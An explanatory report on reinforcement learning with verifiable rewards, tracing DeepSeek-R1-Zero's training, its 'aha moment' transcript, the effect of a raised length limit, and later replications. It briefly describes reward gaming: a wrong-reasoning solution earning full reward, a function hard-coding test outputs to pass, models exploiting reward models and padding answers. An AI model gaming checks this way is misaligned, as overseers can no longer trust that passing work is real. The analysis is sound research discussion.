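# Long reasoning from reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, without a designed reasoning process

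## What does it mean to train a model only on whether its answer is right?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) further trains a language model that has already learned to predict text. The model writes answers to problems whose solutions a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming, and the training makes answers like those that passed the check more likely. During 2024 and 2025 this became a standard stage in building large language models. With enough of this training, models wrote much longer workings before they answered, checked intermediate results, and sometimes dropped an approach halfway to try another. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its developers rewarded only correct answers and a fixed layout, and did not write out a reasoning procedure for the model to follow.

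### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). These probabilities depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that really came next. The result is called a base model. The base model behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 671 billion weights, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Pretraining favours likely text, which is often wrong or beside the point. For example, a base model that receives an exam question may well continue with the next exam question instead of answering.

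Software produces text from such a model one token at a time. It draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The same question can therefore yield a different answer each time, and one early token can change the rest of a solution. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) gave a 70-billion-weight base model the problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with five worked examples in the prompt. A single sampled answer was wrong 77.7% of the time. When they sampled 96 answers to each problem and took the most common one, the error rate fell to 41.5%. So on many problems the correct answer was the most common one, even though most of the sampled answers were wrong.

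The worked examples in the prompt led the model to write out its working before its answer, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. The usual explanation for why it helps is that the network does a fixed amount of computation per token, so writing down intermediate results gives the model more computation and a place to keep them. But *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reports that accuracy fell when the models of that time wrote a solution before the answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that the written chain need not match the computation inside the network, and this applies to everything that follows.

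Supervised fine-tuning is one way to turn a base model into one that answers questions. Developers collect questions with good answers and train the model to imitate them, using the same next-token prediction as in pretraining. The model learns the style of the examples as well as their content, so if the human solutions go from one line of algebra to the next without comment, the model's solutions will too. *DeepSeek-R1* treats this as a drawback and argues that human-written solutions often leave out reflection and checking.

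Reinforcement learning supplies no text to imitate. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, describes a short cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions, then adjusting the weights towards the answers that received a high score, called the reward. The cycle repeats, using the same questions many times. It can only raise the probability of text that the model itself produced, so some of the sampled answers have to be right. If every answer to a question is wrong, a right-or-wrong score is the same for all of them and gives no basis for favouring any.

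Until recently the score usually came from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. This suits a request such as explaining opportunity cost, where clarity and helpfulness are matters of judgment. For a sum, it is simpler to check whether the answer is right.

### Scoring the answer or scoring the steps

An outcome-only reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward scores each step. A GSM8K problem shows the difference. A man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? The garbled solution below came from a model that Uesato and colleagues trained only on final answers, and they chose it as an especially bad example. The sound solution is included for comparison.

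| | Sound solution | Garbled solution |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 3 outings × 2 masks = 6 masks a day | 3 outings × 2 masks = 6 masks a day |
| Step 2 | 2 days × 6 masks = 12 masks | "there are 2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 masks |
| Final answer | 12 | 12 |
| Outcome-only reward | 1 | 1 |
| Process reward for each step | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

An outcome-only reward gives the two solutions the same score, so training pushes the model towards both equally. A process reward gives them different scores at step 2. To rank whole solutions, the step scores have to be combined. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the estimated probabilities that each step is correct. If a judge gave the garbled step 0.1 and every other step 0.9, the sound solution would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the other would score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

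Outcome-only scoring also gives no credit for correct steps in a solution that ends in a wrong answer. A solution with nine correct steps and a mistake in the tenth earns 0, the same as gibberish. Lightman and colleagues describe this as a credit assignment problem: most sampled solutions to hard problems contain a mistake somewhere, so another score of 0 gives little information about where the mistake is.

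Uesato and colleagues trained a model on final answers, then asked human annotators to check solutions that had reached the right answer. The annotators found at least one wrong step in about 20% of them. This estimate is rough, ranging from about 8% if both annotators had to object to about 32% if one was enough. Uesato and colleagues also note that the risk is lower in mathematics, because wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers. They expect rewards for right answers and rewards for right steps to differ more in other domains.

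Outcome-only reward is attractive because it needs less human labeling. To train a model that judges reasoning steps, Lightman and colleagues needed people to produce about 800,000 labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions. GSM8K already includes the final answer to each problem, which is one to four tokens long. This report later considers whether step labels are worth collecting, but DeepSeek did not use them.

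### How a program checks an answer

A verifier is a program or rule that decides whether an answer is correct. In mathematics, the prompt tells the model to mark its final answer, commonly with a typesetting command that draws a box around it. The verifier extracts that answer and compares it with a stored reference answer. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20. The response can add them in any order and at any length, and it earns a reward of 1 if the box contains 77.

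The comparison has to allow for correct answers written in different forms. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote rules under which 0.5 and 1/2 count as the same number, spaces make no difference, units are optional, and the factors of a polynomial may appear in either order. DeepSeek's verifier for mathematics works similarly, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The company left proofs out of its training problems because it is difficult for a program to tell whether a proof is correct. As DeepSeek then used it, the method was limited to problems that end in a short answer a program can compare.

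Code has no single reference answer, so the verifier runs the program. In Lambert's example, the task is to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the verifier checks that inputs of 0, 1 and 10 produce 0, 1 and 55. The reward is 1 if all three checks pass and 0 otherwise, although some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed. A function that hard-codes those three outputs would also pass. The competition problems in DeepSeek's training data came with larger sets of hidden tests, which covered speed as well as correctness.

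The verifier does not read the chain of thought in either case. It is also fixed software, unlike a reward model, which is a neural network with weaknesses. DeepSeek's researchers say they kept reward models away from reasoning tasks because, over a long training run, models tend to find answers that a reward model scores highly but that aren't good.

### Where the name comes from

The term RLVR dates from November 2024, when Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, described a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. They took the usual set-up for reinforcement learning from human preferences and put a verification function where the reward model had been. For a question x and an answer y, the function is

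v(x, y) = α if y is correct, and 0 otherwise,

with α set to 10 after some pilot runs. Training then maximises the average of v(x, y) − β·KL. The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of drifting. They also deducted 10 points from any answer that ran out of room before it ended.

Lambert recalls that the team nearly called the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. They preferred "verifiable" because a coding problem has many correct solutions, with no single true one, but tests can still check them. Lambert acknowledges that the idea is much older than the label. Updating a model according to whether its answer was correct is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning, and researchers had been trying versions of it on language models since at least 2022, including the one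 that produced the garbled face-mask solution.

Lambert and colleagues applied the method as the last stage of training Tülu 3, after supervised fine-tuning and a round of training on human preferences. They used about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program can check. The smallest model's accuracy rose modestly, from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on harder competition problems. The team also capped answers at 2,048 tokens, which left little room for very long reasoning to develop. Lambert credits OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 as the first models to succeed with this kind of training.

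### MATH, AIME and pass@1

Two sets of competition problems come up often in this literature. Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH in 2021. It has 12,500 problems from American high-school contests, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, across seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. The best model they tested solved 6.9% of the test problems. They also gave a few university students an hour to solve 20 of the problems. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. Many papers now report results on MATH-500, a smaller test from Lightman and colleagues. They wanted more training problems, so they moved 4,500 of the test problems into their training set and kept the other 500, chosen at random, for evaluation.

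AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is harder, and Hendrycks and colleagues put its problems at the top of their five levels. The Mathematical Association of America runs it every year in two versions of 15 problems each. Every answer in the 2024 set is a whole number from 0 to 999, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), a study of language models and mathematics, so matching answers is trivial and a blind guess has about one chance in a thousand of being right. Because the exam is new each year, a model whose training data predates it cannot have been trained on its problems. For this reason, *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, tests on the 2025 edition, which students took on 6 and 12 February of that year.

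The usual score on both sets is pass@1, the share of problems that a model gets right with one sampled answer. Since sampling is random, evaluators normally draw several answers to each problem and average the results. If a model solves a problem in 4 of 16 tries, that problem adds 0.25 to the pass@1 tally but counts as fully solved under pass@16, which requires only one correct answer out of sixteen. An AIME set has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points, and small gaps between models mean very little.

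### The puzzle

A verifier marks each answer only as right or wrong, so a careful derivation, a long ramble that stumbles on the right number and a lucky one-line guess all earn the same reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with rewards for correct answers and for keeping to a required layout, neither of which judged the content of its reasoning. During training, its pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from about one problem in six to more than three in four, and its chains of thought grew longer, with more checking and more second attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* states, "We do not explicitly teach the model how to reason". Andrej Karpathy, in a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that models under this kind of training "spontaneously develop strategies" that look like reasoning to humans.

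## How was DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained, and what changed as it trained?

DeepSeek first described the run in January 2025, in a short preprint (a paper posted before peer review). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a fuller account, including the training settings, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* that September. DeepSeek later expanded the preprint to match, adding the cost and more measurements from the run.

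### The recipe

Training started from the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek's researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning, the usual next step, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

To get a text predictor to answer questions, the researchers put each question into a fixed template, a short passage that introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant and ends where the assistant's reply should start. In the passage, the assistant first reasons and then gives the answer, with each part between its own pair of markers, so the most likely continuation is some reasoning followed by an answer. The template asks for reasoning, but the researchers deliberately left out any mention of checking, reflection or second attempts, to see what would develop without it.

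Each training step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions to update the model's weights once. The update favoured answers that scored above the average for their question. The run lasted 10,400 steps and used about 5.3 million answers. Generating answers in batches of 8,192, enough for 16 steps, saved time but meant that some answers came from a version of the model up to 15 updates old.

The reasoning questions that *DeepSeek-R1* lists fall into four groups:

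- about 26,000 mathematics problems, from school exams and regional contests up to international olympiads
- about 17,000 programming-contest problems, plus some real bugs from public code repositories
- 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, nearly half of them in chemistry
- 15,000 logic questions, such as brain teasers, ciphers and number puzzles

The list of training questions has about 80,000 entries, all in Chinese or English. Guo and colleagues report that the whole run made 1.6 passes through the training questions, but 10,400 steps of 32 questions each would make about four passes through a list of this size. The run may have used more questions than the list includes.

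Each answer was scored on correctness and on layout, meaning whether the model put its reasoning between the right markers, and the two scores counted equally. The layout score probably mattered only at the beginning, because once all 16 answers to a question followed the layout, they differed only in their correctness scores. For the science questions, correctness meant picking the right option out of four to eight, so a blind guess had at least a one-in-eight chance of being right.

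Like the Tülu 3 team, DeepSeek penalized the model for drifting from a reference model. The penalty was small, and every 400 steps the researchers replaced the reference with the latest version of the model. The model could therefore change a lot over the full run, because the penalty only discouraged it from differing greatly from its version a few hundred steps earlier.

The run used 512 Nvidia H800 GPUs for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The later work that turned R1-Zero into the public model DeepSeek-R1 brought the total to $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek had spent roughly $6 million on the base model, so the reinforcement learning was cheap only for a company that already had such a model. DeepSeek's cost table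 also doesn't list its earlier experiments on smaller models, some of which failed. Models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights showed no meaningful improvement on AIME, and their answers tended to become repetitive as the answers grew longer. Clear gains appeared only in models with 32 billion weights or more.

### How much better it got

During training, the model's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6%, or about 5 of the 30 problems, to 77.9%, or about 23. (The January preprint gave the final score as 71.0%.) When DeepSeek sampled many answers to each problem and took the most common one, the score rose to 86.7%, or 26 problems.

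The starting figure exaggerates the gain. A base model does badly on an exam partly because it has had no practice at answering questions, and almost any further training would help with that. DeepSeek-V3 is a better comparison. DeepSeek trained it from the same base model in the conventional way, with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning aimed at general usefulness, and it scored 39.2%. Conventional training therefore achieved more than a third of the gain, but R1-Zero still scored about twice as high as DeepSeek-V3. The table compares the two models on this and other tests.

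| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% |
| Chinese high-school olympiad, 2024 | 43.2% | 88.1% |
| MATH-500 | 90.2% | 95.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 36.2% | 50.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 59.1% | 75.8% |
| Aider-Polyglot (practical software work) | 49.6% | 12.2% |
| IF-Eval (following precise instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% |
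| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 70.0% | 24.7% |

R1-Zero is ahead on the tests that resemble its training questions and far behind on the last three. Its IF-Eval score is lower than the base model's 58.6%, so the training made it worse at following precise instructions. It also mixed English and Chinese within a single answer. The AlpacaEval result is probably less bad than it looks. A language model judges that test, and DeepSeek showed it only the part of each response after the reasoning, which for R1-Zero was often just the final answer.

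The AIME score may be inflated for two reasons. DeepSeek used AIME as its main benchmark while developing the method, so some of its choices may suit AIME better than other exams. The test problems could also have been in the base model's pretraining data, which runs to July 2024, months after students took that year's AIME. DeepSeek deleted any text that shared a run of about ten words with a test question or its solution, which removed about six million texts in mathematics alone, but *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this kind of filter cannot catch paraphrases.

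Two other results make it unlikely that leaked problems account for much of the gain. The Chinese olympiad took place after the cutoff for the base model's training data, and R1-Zero's lead over DeepSeek-V3 is wider there than on AIME. DeepSeek also tested its finished model, DeepSeek-R1, on the 2025 AIME, whose problems did not exist when the base model was trained. R1 solved 11.3 of 15 problems on average, against 3.3 for DeepSeek-V3. R1 went through several more stages of training than R1-Zero, but its result shows that the family's advantage over DeepSeek-V3 extends to new problems.

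DeepSeek also tracked MATH-500 accuracy by difficulty level during training. On levels 1 to 3, accuracy quickly reached 0.90 to 0.95 and stayed there. It rose from about 0.78 to 0.95 on level 4, and from about 0.55 to 0.90 on level 5, the hardest. Most of the improvement was therefore on problems the base model had been getting wrong about half the time. Small differences between levels mean little, since only 43 of the 500 problems, for example, are at level 1, where an accuracy of 95% to 97% means one or two failures. MATH dates from 2021, and leaked solutions are a bigger worry for it than for AIME. But any leaked solutions would already have been in the base model, so leakage alone can't explain the rise in accuracy, unless the training made the solutions easier to recall.

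Programming improved less evenly. On LiveCodeBench, R1-Zero solved 98% of the easy problems, 59% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones.

### Longer answers and more second thoughts

The average length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers to the training questions rose steadily during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek's researchers also looked for words that might signal that the model was reviewing its own work. Three people each suggested words, and the researchers merged the suggestions into a list of ten: wait, mistake, however, but, retry, error, verify, wrong, evaluate and check. By the end of training, the model used these words five to seven times as often as at the start.

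The word count is a rough measure. "But" and "however" are common in English, so a model that wrote five times as much in the same style would use them five times as often. A rate per thousand tokens would correct for length, but *DeepSeek-R1* uses both "frequency" and "count", and it is hard to tell which the curve shows. The word list is also in English, so it would miss second thoughts written in Chinese.

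"Wait" is more informative than the other nine words because textbooks and model solutions rarely use it. It was nearly absent early in the run, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In Nature, Guo and colleagues describe the sudden increase as an "aha moment" that marks a distinct change in the model's pattern of reasoning and clearly shows its "self-evolution".

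### The "aha moment" transcript

The phrase "aha moment" comes from an answer that an intermediate version of R1-Zero wrote during training. It is probably the most widely quoted piece of evidence from the whole episode, so it is worth going through line by line. The question asks for the sum of the real solutions of

√(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1.

The model squared both sides to get a − √(a + x) = x². It isolated the remaining square root, squared again, and arrived at

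x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0.

All of this is correct. DeepSeek then omits some of the text, and the transcript resumes with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The model wrote that it would re-evaluate the problem step by step. It started again from the original equation, squared both sides, and got √(a + x) = a − x², which it had already reached on its first attempt. It then wrote that it could square both sides again, and the printed transcript ends there, before any answer.

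The fourth-degree equation looks hard to solve for x, but it is only a quadratic in a, and it factorises as

(x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) = 0.

Squaring introduced some false solutions. The original equation requires x to be at least 0 and x² to be no more than a, and only one root meets both conditions, so the sum is just that root, (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. (If a is 3, this gives x = 1, and √(3 − √4) is 1.) The key step is to treat a as the unknown, which the model doesn't do in the printed lines. It breaks off and starts again in an unusually human tone, which is a kind of backtracking. But it doesn't catch a mistake, since the visible working contains none, or reach the solution by going back, though the omitted text may well include both. The printed transcript is evidence about how the model had begun to write, but much weaker evidence about whether writing that way helped.

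Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper for Nature, is sceptical for a more general reason. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, he points out that the reward goes to every token of a correct answer, including any tangents and dead ends. If a pointless "wait, let me reconsider" appears in a solution that comes out right, the training reinforces it too. He says it is strange to train on outcomes alone and then "delude yourself that it learned something about the process". His objection is a good reason not to read the word "wait" as a sign of insight, but it is a weaker argument against the idea that restarts were useful on average. If they never helped, answers with restarts would be right no more often than answers without them, and training would not systematically favour them. The curve for "wait" can't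 show whether restarts helped, because it records how often the word appeared and not how often the restart that followed changed the answer.

The January preprint described the episode as an aha moment for both the model and the researchers watching it. The Nature article leaves out that sentence but keeps the phrases "aha moment" and "self-evolution". According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's team cut back on describing the model in human terms in response to the reviewers' comments.

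### What happened at step 8,200

For most of the run, the software cut off each of the model's answers at 32,768 tokens, very roughly 24,000 English words. At step 8,200, DeepSeek's researchers doubled the limit to 65,536 tokens. In the methods section of the Nature paper, Guo and colleagues report that accuracy and answer length both jumped substantially at that step, and they attribute this to the new limit. In the main text of the same article, they write that the growth in length was "driven only by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". The two statements contradict each other, at least for the last fifth of the run.

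Set out by training step, the run looks like this:

| Training steps | Limit on answer length | Use of "wait" | Answer length and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 4,000 | 32,768 tokens | Nearly absent | Rising |
| 4,000 to 7,000 | 32,768 tokens | Occasional | Rising |
| From about 8,000 | 65,536 tokens from step 8,200 | Spikes | Both jump at step 8,200 |

An answer that runs into the token limit stops before the final result, so the verifier finds nothing to match and the answer normally earns no accuracy reward. Under the old limit, training therefore discouraged the longest answers, including those that would have been correct with more room. Doubling the limit removed that pressure for answers between 32,768 and 65,536 tokens. Answers that wander, restart and check themselves are likely to be over-represented in that range, which would make "wait" more common too. That link to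 "wait" is an inference, as Guo and colleagues attribute only the jumps in length and accuracy to the limit.

The timing is consistent with the inference but doesn't prove it. DeepSeek places the spikes after step 8,000, which could equally be shortly before or shortly after the limit changed. "Wait" had also appeared occasionally for thousands of steps under the old limit, so its use might have risen anyway. DeepSeek reports no second run with the limit unchanged.

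The account of gradual change still holds. The token limit did not change for more than 8,000 steps, and during that time the answers grew longer, reflective words became more frequent and "wait" began to appear. No one had written these habits into the reward or the template. The higher limit did not force the model to write longer answers either, since a model with room for 65,536 tokens could have kept using 3,000. It was still the reward that favoured longer answers once the limit allowed them.

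The evidence is much weaker for the popular claim that the model learned to stop and think again suddenly, in a moment of discovery late in its training. The most abrupt recorded changes came at, or very close to, a point where people had changed the settings, and at least two of them (length and accuracy) followed directly from that change. Anyone who cites the jump as evidence that abilities can appear without warning in this kind of training would need to show that it would have happened without the new limit.

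Other settings also affected length. For example, the cap on Tülu 3's answers was a sixteenth of R1-Zero's first limit. The choice of algorithm may matter too. PPO, the older method that DeepSeek's algorithm simplifies, applies the penalty for drift to each token, and *DeepSeek-R1* notes that this can implicitly penalize long answers. DeepSeek's algorithm avoids this effect.

A fairly small experiment would resolve most of the remaining uncertainty. Someone with a saved copy of the model from step 8,200 could continue training it under the old length limit, then compare how often "wait" appears per thousand tokens in this version and the original. If the word became just as common under the old limit, DeepSeek's account of a spontaneous change would look much stronger.

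## Have other models and other teams shown the same thing?

DeepSeek's account rests on one large run whose settings changed near the end. Other groups have trained other models on right-or-wrong rewards, and most saw scores and answer length rise together. Checking and backtracking appeared during training in some models, were already common in others before it started, and stayed rare in at least one.

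### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI was the first company to present a model of this kind. It introduced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024), a post dated 12 September 2024, four months before DeepSeek's preprint. The full version of o1 had a pass@1 of 74.4% on AIME 2024. The early version that OpenAI released that day, o1-preview, scored 44.6%, and GPT-4o, its general-purpose model at the time, scored 9.3%. OpenAI has since retired o1-preview and deprecated o1.

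OpenAI wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought taught o1 to notice and correct its mistakes, split difficult steps into easier ones, and try something else when an approach was failing. DeepSeek later described much the same behaviors in R1-Zero.

But OpenAI did not name the base model, describe the training problems, define the reward or say how much computing power it used, so outsiders have little basis for judging how those habits arose. The reward may have depended only on final answers, or it may have scored individual steps too. For its best AIME result, 93%, OpenAI sampled 1,000 answers to each problem and ranked them with "a learned scoring function", which may also have been used in training.

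OpenAI also decided not to show users the raw chain of thought, partly for competitive reasons and partly because it wanted to be able to monitor reasoning that hadn't been trained to look acceptable. Outsiders could therefore examine only a few published examples. *o1 a technical primer*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, infers that o1 has no separate search program and explores alternatives within its own writing, but concedes that nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how o1 works. The post is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce long, self-correcting reasoning, but it doesn't show whether a right-or-wrong reward is enough.

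### Kimi k1.5

Moonshot AI published *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025) on 22 January 2025, the same month as DeepSeek's preprint. Its researchers also rewarded their model only for correct answers. The model's responses grew longer and more accurate during training, and the finished model scored 77.5% on AIME 2024, close to R1-Zero's 77.9%.

Unlike R1-Zero, Kimi k1.5 went through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The examples included a warm-up set whose solutions showed planning, reflection and exploration, so the model had already imitated the habits that DeepSeek hoped would develop on their own. Moonshot also penalized length to keep answers from growing too much. Kimi k1.5's results make it much less likely that R1-Zero's scores were a fluke of one company's set-up, but they are weak evidence on whether checking and backtracking develop without examples.

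### The open replications of 2025

DeepSeek released R1-Zero's weights, and academic groups soon tried the recipe on models small enough to afford. The cheapest attempt was TinyZero, from the University of California, Berkeley, which used Countdown, a television game show's number puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 6, 8 and 25 make 105, because (25 + 8) × 3 + 6 = 105. Jiayi Pan, the doctoral student who led the work, reported that a base model with 3 billion weights learned to search and to check its attempts. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* quotes Pan: "We reproduced DeepSeek R1-Zero in the CountDown game, and it just works".

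The headline overstates the result, because TinyZero reproduced the training method on only one puzzle, Countdown, and its small model could not do what R1 does. Countdown also suits this kind of training unusually well, because solutions are hard to find but trivial to check. A model scores better almost immediately if it tries a combination, checks it against the target and tries another when it misses. In mathematics, it is often much harder to tell that an approach has failed.

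Zeng, Huang and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology had finished many of their experiments before DeepSeek published R1. Their first project, SimpleRL, used PPO, an older algorithm related to DeepSeek's, to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-weight base model that Alibaba had specialized for mathematics. They trained it on only 8,000 examples, without supervised fine-tuning or a reward model. They arrived at nearly the same recipe as DeepSeek independently, which suggests that the method was simple enough for several groups to find at once. The model did better still when it first imitated long chains of thought for the same 8,000 examples.

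*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) describes a larger run, also with plain PPO and a rule-based reward, on models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The training left out the penalty for drifting from a reference model, and response length and scores still rose, which shows that the effect depends on neither GRPO nor that penalty. The 32-billion-weight version started from the same base model as one of DeepSeek's own experiments and beat it on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond in a tenth of the training steps. Steps can differ in how much computation they use, so this doesn't establish that the run used a tenth of the computation. ByteDance and Tsinghua University produced another replication on a Qwen2.5 model with DAPO, their modified version of GRPO.

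These replications are weaker evidence because they rely on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, whose base models already follow instructions and check some of their work before any reinforcement learning. To address this, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models from several families for *SimpleRL-Zoo*. They trained every model using GRPO with the same settings, on problems from GSM8K and MATH. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no reward for layout, which made it even simpler than R1-Zero's.

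Accuracy improved in all ten models, and answers grew longer in all but Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That model's accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 samples per problem, still rose from 8.6% to 24.0%, so a model can improve considerably from this training without writing longer answers.

Zeng and colleagues then looked for changes in how the models reasoned. They consider keyword counts, the kind of measure DeepSeek used, a poor guide to reflection, so they had GPT-4o read the answers and mark which ones contained checking, backtracking and similar behaviour. The results differed sharply between models:

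- In Mistral-Small-24B, from the French company Mistral, checking and backtracking went from almost none of the answers to about half.
- In Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, checking became roughly three to four times as common.
- In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, these habits were frequent at the start and hardly changed.
- In Mistral-7B, they stayed rare. Many of its answers ran into the length limit, and on inspection they were gibberish in a mixture of languages.

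The Mistral-Small-24B result is better evidence than DeepSeek's "aha moment". In the example that Zeng and colleagues print, the trained model substitutes its solution into the original expression, finds that it fails, writes "let's try another possibility" and reaches the right answer. The printed R1-Zero transcript shows neither a caught error nor a successful second attempt. GPT-4o may have made some mistakes in its labels, but a change from almost none to half is too large for occasional mislabelling to explain.

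Longer answers are not always useful either. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, 2025) started from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they had first fine-tuned on the output of an existing reasoning model. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, both models wrote more and more until they hit the 16,000-token limit, and their accuracy then fell. With enough training, a model also began to pad its answers to hard questions with repetition. Training became stable only after the researchers made the reward depend on length and added a penalty for repetition.

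### How much depends on the size of the model

DeepSeek's early experiments failed on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights but succeeded on models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion, and DeepSeek concluded that the method needs a sufficiently capable base model. The table lists accuracy before and after training for the ten models of *SimpleRL-Zoo*, with the AIME figures averaged over 32 samples per problem.

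| Base model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15.8% → 34.4% | 0.3% → 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.6% → 59.0% | 0.1% → 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6% → 78.2% | 0.3% → 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.6% → 80.2% | 8.6% → 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.4% → 80.2% | 3.4% → 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.6% → 82.4% | 4.5% → 27.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.2% → 15.8% | 0.0% → 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 19.4% → 39.6% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
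| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.6% → 23.0% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 43.6% → 70.6% | 0.5% → 13.1% |

Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models mostly reach higher scores. Across families, size explains much less of the difference. Qwen2.5-7B reached 15.6% on AIME, while the slightly larger Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 0.2% even though it had learned to check its work more often. Checking doesn't help much if the model rarely has a correct answer to check. What a model learned in pretraining seems to matter at least as much as its size, and DeepSeek later trained a Qwen2-Math-7B model to 22.3%.

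A likely reason is that the model learns nothing from a question unless at least one sampled answer is right. With DeepSeek's 16 answers per question, a model that gets a problem right 10% of the time will produce at least one correct answer about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). If its chance is 0.3%, which was Qwen2.5-7B's average on AIME before training, that figure drops to about 5%. Zeng and colleagues found that the training fails when the problems are too hard for the base model, so they matched the difficulty to each model. Unsuitable problems may have contributed to DeepSeek's failures with small models, although DeepSeek attributes them to the models' limited capacity.

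Small models can, however, learn long reasoning from a larger model's solutions. DeepSeek trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, in two ways. It scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% after supervised fine-tuning on R1's written solutions (distillation). Even a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 55.5% by distillation, well above the 32B model trained with reinforcement learning. So the main obstacle for small models seems to be finding good solutions on their own.

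The comparison makes distillation look better than it should, because it leaves out the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek first had to run on a model twenty times the size to get R1's solutions. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* also used reinforcement learning to take the same base model above 47.0%.

### More computing power and a trillion weights

OpenAI reported in 2024 that o1's AIME accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of computation used for reinforcement learning. The chart's horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the computation by the same factor. Even a steady rise on the chart therefore means that each extra percentage point took more computation than the last. OpenAI did not give the amounts, so nobody outside the company can work out how much computation an extra point required.

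Yeo and colleagues trained the same starting model with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, using the same number of training samples for each version. The 8,000-token version beat the 4,000-token version, as they expected, but it also beat the 16,000-token one. They suggest that a model needs more training to make use of a higher limit.

The largest published test is *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, July 2026). Researchers at Ant Group and Renmin University of China applied reinforcement learning to a base model with a trillion weights, using no human-written solutions. The model learned more from each sampled answer than a version with 104 billion weights, and it levelled off at a higher score. The researchers report that self-verification and orderly formatting developed without anyone asking for them. On seven mathematics benchmarks, the model performs comparably to leading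 models.

Tang and colleagues did encourage long answers, though. In the first stage of training, they counted every token equally, so a long correct answer changed the weights more than a short one, and they raised the length limit in steps. They note that standard GRPO is often biased towards long answers too. Once the answers had become bloated, the researchers took the shortest correct ones, had the model cut redundant passages, and trained the original base model to imitate the result. They then ran two more stages of reinforcement learning. *Ring-Zero* is therefore good evidence that checking develops at a much larger scale, but not that long answers develop unaided.

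### Beyond mathematics and contest programming

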